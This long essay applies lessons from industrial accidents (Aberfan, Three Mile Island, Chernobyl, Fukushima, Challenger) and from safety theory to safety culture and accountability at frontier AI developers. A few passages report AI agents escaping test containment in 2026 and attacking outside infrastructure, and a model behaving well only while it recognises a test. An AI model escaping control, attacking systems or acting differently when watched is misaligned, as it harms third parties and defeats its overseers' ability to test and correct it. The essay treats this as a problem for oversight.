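# Lessons from industrial accidents for safety culture and accountability in AI development

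## How accident investigators explain disasters

An industrial accident is a sudden, serious loss in an activity that an organisation designs and runs, such as an explosion at a refinery, a meltdown in a reactor or the crash of an airliner. Governments often hold public inquiries into the worst accidents, and the inquiries of the past sixty years form a large record of how companies and agencies unintentionally cause deaths. Engineers and sociologists have developed theories from that record, legislators have based legal duties on it, and researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) now draw on it too. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also run activities that could do great harm, and they do so under heavy commercial pressure.

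The British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. In a lecture, Nancy Leveson (2011), a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the simplest explanation, a chain of personal lapses: someone overslept, the doors stayed open, the boatswain did not check them, and the captain was in a hurry. Under that explanation, the remedy is to punish or retrain the crew.

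Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes the conditions that the chain of events leaves out. The first officer normally stayed on deck to see the doors shut, but went back to the wheelhouse early that day to keep to the schedule, as officers commonly did. The ship was also off its usual route. The loading ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach the upper vehicle deck at high spring tides, so crews flooded the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. A modification to fix this had to wait for a refit later that year. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whose analysis the book follows, traced the capsize to people who made separate decisions about the ship, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable, none of whom could see how their choices would combine. On this analysis, a ferry company should expect that a sailor will sometimes fall asleep, and should run its ships so that they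 can survive it.

After an accident, investigators can usually find a rule that someone broke. Leveson (2004) points out that workers almost never follow written procedures exactly, because workload and deadlines make small deviations sensible. Staff can even hurt an employer without striking by following every rule exactly, which is called "working to rule". Because deviations are so common, investigators can easily blame them for accidents, which helps explain why they attribute 70–80% of accidents to operator error. The American sociologist Charles Perrow adds in *Accidents, Normal* that companies have a motive to blame the operator, because they then need only a better operator and can leave the plant as it is.

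### Warnings that nobody puts together

The British sociologist Barry Turner was among the first to look for a common pattern behind the lapses. Turner's 1976 article *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* compared three public inquiries, and the book *Man-Made Disasters* followed in 1978. Both describe a disaster as a sequence. At first, people share beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions to match. Turner called the next stage the incubation period. It often lasts years, during which events that contradict those beliefs pile up and people overlook or misread them. A triggering event then shows that the beliefs were wrong, and the disaster follows. After the rescue, an inquiry helps to bring beliefs and rules back into line with the facts.

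One of the three inquiries concerned Aberfan, the Welsh village where a tip of colliery waste slid down a mountainside in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Witnesses had watched the foot of the tip move 20 to 30 feet downhill in six months, judging the distance by eye against a dead tree, according to tribunal evidence reproduced by the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2016). The scar of a 1944 slide was still visible nearby. The tribunal blamed "not villains but decent men" (quoted in Barnes, *Aberfan 50 years on*, 2016) and held that no new tipping should have begun at the site without a full survey, boreholes and drainage (Petley, *Aberfan*, 2016).

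Turner called this a failure of foresight and looked for its causes in the way organisations handle information. The retrospective *Barry Turner* lists the main ones. Fixed beliefs lead managers to dismiss complaints from outsiders, or to concentrate on a decoy problem while a bigger one grows unnoticed. Nobody assembles information that is held in several places. Precautions go out of date and people stop observing them. People are also reluctant to fear the worst. Turner thought that by the time something triggers the disaster, the nature of the last error hardly matters. He also remarked that organisations achieve coordination by getting their decision-makers to "neglect the same kinds of consideration". If so, a shared blind spot is partly a by-product of working well together, and hiring more careful people will not remove it.

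These explanations are prone to hindsight bias. An investigator who knows the outcome can always find warnings, and Turner cautioned against judging decision-makers by them. Perrow also pointed out that inquiries find conditions A and B at the plant that exploded, but nobody visits the plants that had A and B and did not explode. American inspectors declared a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it released toxic gas. The same agency returned afterwards and called it an accident waiting to happen. Inquiry reports therefore help explain how an organisation can fail, but they are poor evidence of how often a given warning sign leads to disaster. This limit applies to every case in the following chapters.

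### Accidents that no one could foresee

Perrow, who began from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, argued that nobody could have foreseen some accidents, contrary to what Turner's theory implies. His argument rests on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily understand. Tight coupling means that a disturbance in one part spreads quickly to others, with little slack and few substitutes.

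| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | dams, rail transport | nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | assembly lines, post offices | universities, research firms |

Perrow argued that when a system is both complex and tightly coupled, two or three small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that defeats the safeguards before anyone understands what is happening. He called this a system accident, or a "normal" one, because it is inherent in the design, even though it is rare. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex. Nobody can stop the water once it breaks, but the failure is easy to understand. A university is complex, but its parts are loosely coupled, so it has time to replace an absent teacher or postpone a course. Adding safeguards does not necessarily prevent system accidents, because each one adds a part that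 can interact with the rest. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

Managers cannot easily solve this problem by reorganising either. Operators of a complex system need discretion, because only they can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. But if the system is also tightly coupled, it needs central command, because only the people at the top see the whole system and there is no time to confer. Perrow saw no clear way to have both, and concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign such systems if they could kill hundreds of people in one accident.

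Normal accident theory covers fewer accidents than its fame suggests. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) insisted that a normal accident is one in which everyone tries very hard to be safe. That excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima. Perrow also excluded Bhopal, *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill because he judged that designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, however, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) listed Bhopal and Chernobyl as fitting Perrow's criteria. If an accident was normal in Perrow's sense, punishing the people who ran the plant achieves little, and accountability should focus on the decision to build it.

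Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize Perrow's classification of industries. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred how complex an industry was from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular. Leveson and colleagues add that nuclear weapons, which Perrow put among the most accident-prone systems, have never detonated by accident, while refineries and chemical plants, which they place low on his chart as manufacturing, have many accidents. They misplace chemical plants, which the chart lists separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems. This error doesn't affect their main objection, which is that coupling and complexity belong to particular designs, and engineers can change a design. Prevention also doesn't depend on foreseeing every path to disaster, just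 as a shipowner can provide lifeboats without knowing what will sink the ship.

### Organisations that seldom fail

Rochlin and colleagues in California looked for counterexamples to Perrow in air traffic control, an electricity grid and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. The carriers were the most vivid case, with crews launching and landing jets on a crowded deck even though almost all their members were replaced every forty months. Events there move too fast for the chain of command, so even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck has a duty to halt flight operations when they see a danger, and is not punished for being wrong.

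The researchers also found that crew members constantly checked one another's work. For each landing, a crew sets four arresting-gear engines, which brake the plane, to match its weight and speed, while as many as a dozen people may be listening. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had caught 250,000 planes, which required about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. Crews also trained continuously, and when the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks to crew and equipment rise. Such studies led to the idea of the high-reliability organisation, which avoids disaster through habits such as treating small anomalies as serious and letting the person with the most knowledge decide.

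Leveson and colleagues think those habits don't transfer very far to other organisations, and their reasons bear directly on AI companies. The organisations in the studies had nearly full technical knowledge of what they were doing, and their technology changed slowly. A peacetime carrier can cancel a day's flying with little consequence, so safety rarely has to compete with output. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers decoupled it, with wide spacing between aircraft and separate sectors of airspace, which suggests that Perrow was right about coupling. Even the sailor's power to stop a landing depends on the empty sea around the carrier, where a plane that is waved off is safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing can fly into the path of another aircraft.

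The evidence is also weaker than the label "high-reliability" implies. Dulac and colleagues note that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate compared with many other hazardous activities. According to the later book *Organizing for Reliability*, the original studies examined subunits that may not represent the organisations around them. Researchers who pick only organisations with good records also cannot tell which practices produced those records, which is the reverse of Turner's sampling problem.

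### Accidents in which nothing fails

In Leveson's own theory, accidents often happen without anything breaking, whereas Perrow and the high-reliability researchers assume that something breaks first. At a chemical plant in England, the programmers of a control computer had instructions to make it sound an alarm and leave every setting unchanged if a fault occurred. One day, a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the settings, as specified. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents vented into the air. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in a similar way, when the software mistook a normal, expected signal from the unfolding legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines during the descent.

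In engineering, reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification over a given time under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A plant can make chemicals very reliably while poisoning its neighbours, and a fail-safe device may break often without hurting anyone. Duplicating parts, the remedy favoured in the carrier studies, protects against random breakdowns but not against a wrong specification, because every copy follows it.

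Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers first identify the hazards, meaning the states of a system that can lead to a loss, and then the constraints that keep the system out of those states, such as never adding catalyst without enough cooling. Every level of an organisation helps enforce these constraints, as do the regulators and legislators above it, and all of them need feedback on whether the constraints are being met. An investigator asks which constraint was violated and why the controls failed to enforce it. Usually, people under pressure to cut costs have gradually adjusted their work in ways that each looked reasonable, and the organisation has moved towards the limits of safe operation without anyone intending it.

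This theory is the most useful of the four for software, which does not wear out and mostly causes accidents by doing what its specification requires. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI, arguing that a model's benchmark score, even on a safety benchmark, describes a component and cannot establish that the system around it is safe. One drawback of the theory is that a full map of a control structure can make everything look connected and equally important, a complaint Perrow once made about a diagram in the Turner tradition. Another is that it can leave no one in particular accountable for the loss.

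### Rules and accountability

Safety culture means the shared habits, priorities and incentives that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with output. The phrase spread after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. On a ship with a poor safety culture, for example, officers might routinely leave the bow doors unchecked to keep to the timetable. Process safety means preventing rare, large releases of energy or toxic material, as distinct from everyday injuries such as falls and cuts. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

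Regulation can be prescriptive or goal-setting. Prescriptive regulation specifies the means, such as a warning light on a ship's bridge that shows whether the bow doors are shut. Goal-setting regulation states the result, such as that no ship may sail in an unsafe condition, and leaves the duty holder, the organisation legally responsible for the hazard, to show how it will achieve it. Inspectors can check a prescriptive rule quickly, but it tends to address the last accident and become outdated. Goals suit new technology better, but they depend on the duty holder's candour and on a regulator expert enough to challenge what it is told. The case for goal-setting is much stronger for AI because an emerging technology has no operating experience from which to derive standards, as Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*.

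When prevention fails, the law can hold people to account in four ways. A regulator can impose sanctions such as a fine, a stop-work order or the loss of a licence, often before anyone gets hurt. Victims can bring civil suits for compensation. *Engineering a Safer World* treats the courts as a poor substitute for regulation, because fear of lawsuits can stifle innovation and raise costs. The state can also prosecute the company, which requires stronger proof and carries more stigma but can only make the company pay. Finally, the state can prosecute individuals, who can go to prison.

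The third route fits organisational failure best in principle but has often worked badly. English prosecutors charged the *Herald*'s operator with manslaughter, but the case collapsed in 1990 because the law then required a guilty senior person who could represent the company, and the fault was spread across many people. After Aberfan, even compensation went wrong. The National Coal Board spent up to 76 days of the inquiry denying a liability it had privately accepted, as the political scientist Iain McLean found, and the disaster fund then had to pay £150,000 towards removing the remaining tips, according to Times Higher Education's *It's not too late to say sorry*.

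Harsher accountability can weaken the near-miss reports that investigators depend on. Risk&Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) notes that a climate of blame encourages staff to file more reports but disclose less in them.

### Where the hazards arise in AI development

A frontier developer's work becomes hazardous well before a model reaches customers. In training, computers adjust billions of numerical parameters until the model performs well. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour directly, so the model may acquire skills or tendencies that its makers did not intend. Anyone who steals a copy of the parameters has the model. In testing, staff try to draw out dangerous abilities, often by giving the model tools and a realistic target. Employees also use a new model internally, on the company's own code and research, sometimes with wide access to company systems and before any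 outsider has examined it. Release adds malicious users and the chance that one flaw will recur across millions of conversations.

Kroll and colleagues object to describing risk as coming "from AI" itself. They argue that harm arises when technology, people and institutions interact in a real setting, and that speculation about future inventions draws attention away from those interactions. Their definition of an AI system therefore covers deployed systems. That definition is a poor fit for a July 2026 incident, cited by Barkett and colleagues, in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment while still under evaluation and compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. Kroll and colleagues' method fits the incident better, since a laboratory's test environment, with its staff, deadlines and access controls, is the kind of system Leveson's theory describes.

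## Three Mile Island and Chernobyl: how safety culture became a duty

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant, and cooling water began to escape from one of its two reactors. A light in the control room went off, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to shut it. Another instrument suggested that the reactor held too much water, so they throttled the emergency pumps, as they had been trained to. About half of the core melted. Several studies found that the radiation had a negligible effect on people's health, according to *Three Mile Island*, a review by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress.

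President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported that October. It judged the equipment good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures, but it traced those failures well beyond the control room. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The commission also learned that the same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, warned that a repeat at higher power could uncover the core. He asked the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident. Perrow built normal accident theory on Three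 Mile Island, but the accident fits Turner's account of missed warnings better, because an engineer had described it a year in advance.

The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had missed warnings too. The GAO notes that it had known of many of the deficiencies for some time and considered most of them unimportant. Kemeny's commission concluded that the NRC and the industry needed to change their organisation, procedures and, above all, attitudes. It also urged the industry to set and enforce its own standards of excellence.

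### An industry that inspects itself

The utilities that owned nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO regularly evaluates each plant on site, accredits training, analyses mishaps for all its members, and gives plants technical help. When the NRC described INPO's board, all fourteen directors were chief executives or presidents of the utilities that INPO inspects.

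INPO evaluates a plant by sending a team, including experienced staff from other utilities, to watch people work for about two weeks. It then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the public does not see the grades, but chief executives at other utilities do, and they must attend the meeting to discuss the evaluations. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the journal that the chief executives' involvement was the key to INPO's success. Morris always had a clearer picture of the company's one nuclear plant than of its coal-fired units.

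Utilities faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. In 1975 Congress had amended the Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear liability law, to require the owners of all other reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance covers. The engineer Jack Devanney, a fierce critic of the NRC, argues that Three Mile Island made utilities notice that they were in effect insuring one another. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The industry's mutual insurer also charges plants with good grades less.

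Utilities had other reasons to cooperate. After the accident, the NRC stopped licensing new reactors for months and ordered plants of the same make to shut down temporarily, so owners who had done nothing wrong lost money. A second accident anywhere might have ended nuclear power in the United States. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Most utilities also had a monopoly in their own territory at the time, so they lost no customers by teaching another utility how to run a reactor.

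INPO still needed the backing of a regulator. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect, because the owner could ignore peer pressure without losing any output. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the reactors to shut down. INPO then put its case directly to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left in 1988.

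No American plant has had an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to INPO. The NRC tightened its own rules in the same years, and an INPO executive interviewed in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) gives most of the credit to the utilities' staff. There was also a very near miss at Davis-Besse, a plant INPO had been inspecting for two decades. In 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the reactor's steel lid, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) counts Davis-Besse among the plants with a "chilled work environment", in which managers ignore or even retaliate against workers who raise concerns.

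### Chernobyl and the origin of the term

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986 during a safety test. Engineers wanted to know whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. The crew held the reactor at half power for about eleven hours, then lost control of the power as they reduced it further. They could bring it back only to 200 megawatts, not the 700 the test plan required. Control rods slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons, and nearly all of them were out of the core when the crew went ahead with the test. Soon after the crew triggered an emergency shutdown, the power surged and destroyed the reactor.

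That August a Soviet delegation under the chemist Valery Legasov explained the accident to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna as an improbable coincidence of rule violations by the staff. The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) found this explanation plausible and adopted it in its first report. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the delegation and INSAG both held that the reactor had drawbacks, but that only flagrant violations could have turned them into a disaster. INSAG used the term "safety culture" for what had been missing. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director, its chief engineer and the deputy chief engineer, Anatoly Dyatlov, to ten years each.

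The new term came into wide use before people agreed on its meaning, so INSAG defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). Under this definition, an organisation has a safety culture if its characteristics and attitudes ensure that safety issues receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". INSAG placed obligations on three groups. Governments must give regulators enough staff, money and power, and freedom from undue interference. Managers must define responsibilities, provide training and arrange for independent review. Individuals must question what they are doing, because INSAG considered good procedures inadequate if people follow them mechanically. INSAG expected every organisation to reply "But this is what we do already", so it added a list of questions that organisations could use to check themselves for visible evidence of a safety culture.

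A year later INSAG revised its account of the accident itself. *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992) drew on two new Soviet investigations and gave much more weight to the reactor's design, which had two main defects. The first was that boiling could speed up the nuclear reaction, whereas in most water-cooled reactors it slows the reaction. At Chernobyl, graphite sustained the reaction and the water mostly absorbed neutrons, so under the conditions of the test more steam meant more power, which produced more steam. The second defect was in the control rods, each of which had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing section. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came back down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there sped up before the absorber arrived.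 An emergency shutdown could therefore increase the power at first, and the rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

Engineers had found the rod defect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but never made them.

INSAG also found that several of the alleged violations had broken no rule. No rule forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts. The crew had permission to disconnect the emergency cooling system, and normal procedures required them to disable one of the automatic shutdowns at low power. They had let the number of rods in the core fall below the minimum, but they probably didn't know the figure. The computer that calculated it was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result, and nobody had taught the crew that a low figure made the reactor unstable. INSAG still held that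 the crew had acted badly, most of all by changing the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition. Dyatlov rejected even this version in Nuclear Engineering International and blamed the designers.

The revision matters for accountability, because the court had sent plant staff to prison while the official account still hid the rod defect, and no designer stood trial. It also exposes a weakness in the concept of safety culture. INSAG had diagnosed a poor safety culture in 1986 on the basis of the operators' violations. When several of those turned out to have been permitted, it kept the diagnosis and extended it to the designers, the regulator and the whole Soviet industry. INSAG accepted that the crew had authorisation to disconnect the cooling system and that the disconnection had not affected the accident. It still cited the disconnection as a sign of poor culture,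 because the system stayed off for eleven hours when the test didn't require it. But a diagnosis that survives such a large change in the evidence is hard to refute, and anyone who looks for poor culture after an explosion will probably find it.

In the United States, the duty has remained non-binding. The NRC said in a 2011 policy statement that it expects plant owners to maintain a positive safety culture. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, complains that the statement doesn't require them to.

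### Can anyone measure it beforehand?

If safety culture is a real property of organisations, researchers should be able to measure it before anything goes wrong and use it to predict trouble. An early attempt to measure it at one nuclear plant was discouraging. In *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory found that a safety culture scale did not distinguish between groups of staff they expected to differ.

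*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014), by two NRC researchers and one from INPO, was the largest test. In the summer of 2010, they surveyed staff at 63 sites, 97% of the nuclear plants then operating in the United States. They invited 6,333 randomly chosen people and got 2,876 usable responses, an average of 46 per site. Respondents rated statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the answers for each site and compared them with eleven measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

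| Measure of performance | Correlation with culture score, 2010 | Correlation, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Human error rate | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.30 |
| Injuries to workers | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

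A negative correlation means that plants with better culture scores had less trouble. Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about one. These 13 ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, so differences in culture scores accounted for roughly 7 to 21% of the differences in performance between plants. The effect is moderate and about as large as in other industries.

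These results are good evidence that culture surveys measure something real, but weaker evidence that culture causes safety. Staff at a plant that has just had a run of shutdowns may rate its culture lower because of them. This objection applies less to the following year's figures, but those were mixed, with five of the eleven correlations weaker than in 2010 and six stronger. Some of the outcomes were also partly judgements about culture, since NRC inspectors attribute their findings to causes such as poor decision-making. The researchers made no causal claim. None of the plants had a major accident, so the study concerns the smaller problems that may precede one.

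Almost all the staff surveyed agreed that raising safety concerns was their own responsibility, but their answers to that question predicted very little. Answers about whether colleagues promptly reported problems predicted much more. The survey score was unrelated to the rate of worker injuries, the figure companies most often use to show they are safe.

### Fukushima

Japan had access to all of this by 2011. It belonged to the IAEA, and its utilities belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry had founded after Chernobyl to spread INPO's methods. On 11 March a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out its power supply, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament reported in 2012 that the plant's owner, TEPCO, and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut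 off all power. TEPCO had not built adequate defences, and the regulator had not required it to.

Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. INSAG had named freedom from interference as a condition of safety culture twenty years before the Fukushima accident, and had criticised the Soviet regulator in 1992 for lacking independence. The Japanese government could endorse safety culture without changing who the regulator answered to, and it created a more independent agency only after the accident. A regulator's independence depends on legislation, budgets and appointments, which training in attitudes cannot provide.

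The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also attributed the disaster to ingrained habits of Japanese culture, such as deference to authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming a culture lets the people responsible avoid responsibility. His objection applies to company cultures too, because an inquiry that stops at "poor safety culture" has not established who set the budget or received the warning.

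### Safety culture in AI companies

Frontier AI developers that operate in Europe now have a version of this duty. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture", and the code's indicators of one resemble INSAG's visible evidence: leaders explain the company's safety framework (its policy on which dangerous capabilities to test for and how to respond to them) to staff, employees can challenge decisions about risk, the people who assess risk have enough independence, and nobody suffers retaliation for raising a concern. The code also mentions anonymous surveys of whether staff feel comfortable speaking up.

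The American study supports such surveys, but Morrow and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established what score counts as healthy. Their figures were meaningful because 63 sites answered the same questions. A developer that writes its own questionnaire and interprets its own results learns much less, and outsiders learn almost nothing. A common survey, run by someone other than the companies, would be a cheap improvement.

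The policy researcher David Manheim argued in a 2023 preprint that AI companies lack most of the conditions that produce a safety culture. Nuclear operators agree on what an accident is, and they maintain safe habits through drills and checklists for known dangers. AI researchers disagree about the risks, the harm may fall on other people years later, and the field has taken its norms from universities and startups. Manheim proposed systematic risk analysis, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and audits as substitutes for routine, but warned that audits become a formality where managers don't care about the result. His point about remote harms is weaker now, because AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked outside targets in 2026, giving developers incidents to drill for.

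Those incidents prompted David Robinson, who had led the drafting of OpenAI's safety framework, to resign that autumn. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and was no longer taking enough care as its models grew more capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to adopt the layered safeguards and slow planning of nuclear plants, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that leading AI executives also committed at the White House to internal controls and outside analysts, as an alternative to government rules.

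Robinson oversaw safety reports for twelve model launches, which makes the diagnosis more credible. The remedy is harder to apply to AI than to a reactor. Engineers can add layers of protection to a reactor because they know which physical events each layer must stop, although a safeguard can itself be the hazard, as the control rods at Chernobyl were. AI developers know much less about how their models will fail, and Robinson pointed out that a model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over. The layers that transfer best to AI are those that don't depend on predicting the model's behaviour, such as isolated networks and a second person's approval for risky changes.

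In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, published in October 2026, Akhil Bhardwaj looks to the nuclear industry for a way to organise AI companies. Bhardwaj calls the companies "hostages of one another" and argues that if one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel compelled to follow. Bhardwaj urges them to regulate themselves before they lose credibility and face legal consequences.

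INPO arose among utilities that feared one another's accidents, so each gained when another became safer. AI developers mainly fear one another's speed, because a company that slows down to be safe may lose customers to one that doesn't. A disaster at one AI company could bring harsh laws for all of them, but it could also send that company's customers to its rivals, which could not happen to a utility with a monopoly. No law makes AI developers pay for one another's accidents, no common insurer grades them, and competition law makes them wary of agreeing on a slower pace. Peer inspections like INPO's would also require them to show commercially valuable secrets to their rivals' inspectors.

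The nuclear industry is finding out how much INPO depended on those conditions. Several reactor startups are balking at joining, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*, although the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* reports that one startup, TerraPower, has become a member. AI has far more newcomers, and they can start work without the kind of licence a reactor needs. If governments want AI companies to police one another as utilities did, they will probably have to pass laws that expose each company to the others' failures, for example by making every frontier developer contribute when one of them causes damage it cannot cover. They would also need a regulator able to stop a developer's work, since Peach Bottom's owner changed course only after the NRC had shut the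 plant.

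## Challenger and Columbia: how warnings came to seem normal

NASA, the American space agency, had no outside regulator for its Space Shuttle. It wrote its own safety requirements, decided whether it had met them, and could grant itself waivers. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A Presidential Commission found that the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket had failed. Engineers had been arguing about those seals for more than eight years before the accident.

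The sociologist Diane Vaughan later used the Challenger accident to develop the idea of the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a departure from a safety norm because nothing has yet gone wrong.

### The O-ring record

The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each booster from stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch either ring.

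A 1977 test cast doubt on the backup. Engineers filled a booster case with pressurized water, expecting the joints to tighten, and found that they opened by up to 0.052 inches. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He also drafted two memos, which a superior signed and sent to more senior managers in 1978 and 1979. The Presidential Commission found no reply to them. Thiokol disputed the measurements, and NASA certified the booster in 1980.

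On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one of the rings by 0.053 inches. Marshall did not report this at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982 it accepted that the backup ring might not seal once pressure had built up, and it reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA required such a system to survive a single failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. Headquarters approved one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. The official who signed it denied any connection with that launch and recalled the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had".

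After a flight in February 1984 burned two more rings, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage had held pressure in the laboratory. NASA and Thiokol treated the difference as a safety margin, and Marshall's problem-tracking system listed the erosion as "not a constraint to future launches". Both organisations were now setting an acceptable level of damage for a part that was not supposed to be damaged at all.

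The damage was also becoming more common. The Presidential Commission's table of flights shows damage or heating in the joints between segments on one of the first nine flights and on six of the next fifteen. A safety check was probably one reason for the increase. Technicians tested each joint by forcing air between the two rings. They had raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, and engineers at Marshall and Thiokol came to suspect that the air was blowing holes in the putty that shielded the rings.

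In April 1985, gas got past the first ring in another joint, at the rocket's nozzle, and eroded the backup. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint in July, which formally barred flights until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. He then waived it for six flights in a row. According to the Presidential Commission, the two most senior managers responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

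### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch pad in Florida might fall to 18 °F overnight. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53 °F, and on that flight soot had blown past the first ring. Rubber stiffens in the cold, so it fills a widening gap more slowly. In a call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers said they thought NASA should delay the launch. Marshall's deputy shuttle manager, Judson Lovingood, heard this as a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting more senior managers. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into, and decided not to alert the senior managers.

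A second call began at about 8:45 p.m. Thiokol recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53 °F. Mulloy attacked the reasoning and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for time to talk privately. During the break, a senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then came back on the line and recommended launching, although its engineers still objected. The Presidential Commission was surprised to discover that nobody had invited a safety representative to the call.

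Lund later testified that he and his colleagues had tried to prove that the motor would not work, and could not. In a normal readiness review, the contractor had to prove that it would work. This reversal of the burden of proof decided the outcome. Nobody had flown a booster that cold, so Thiokol lacked the data to show that the launch was unsafe, though under the normal rule the same gap would have been a reason to wait.

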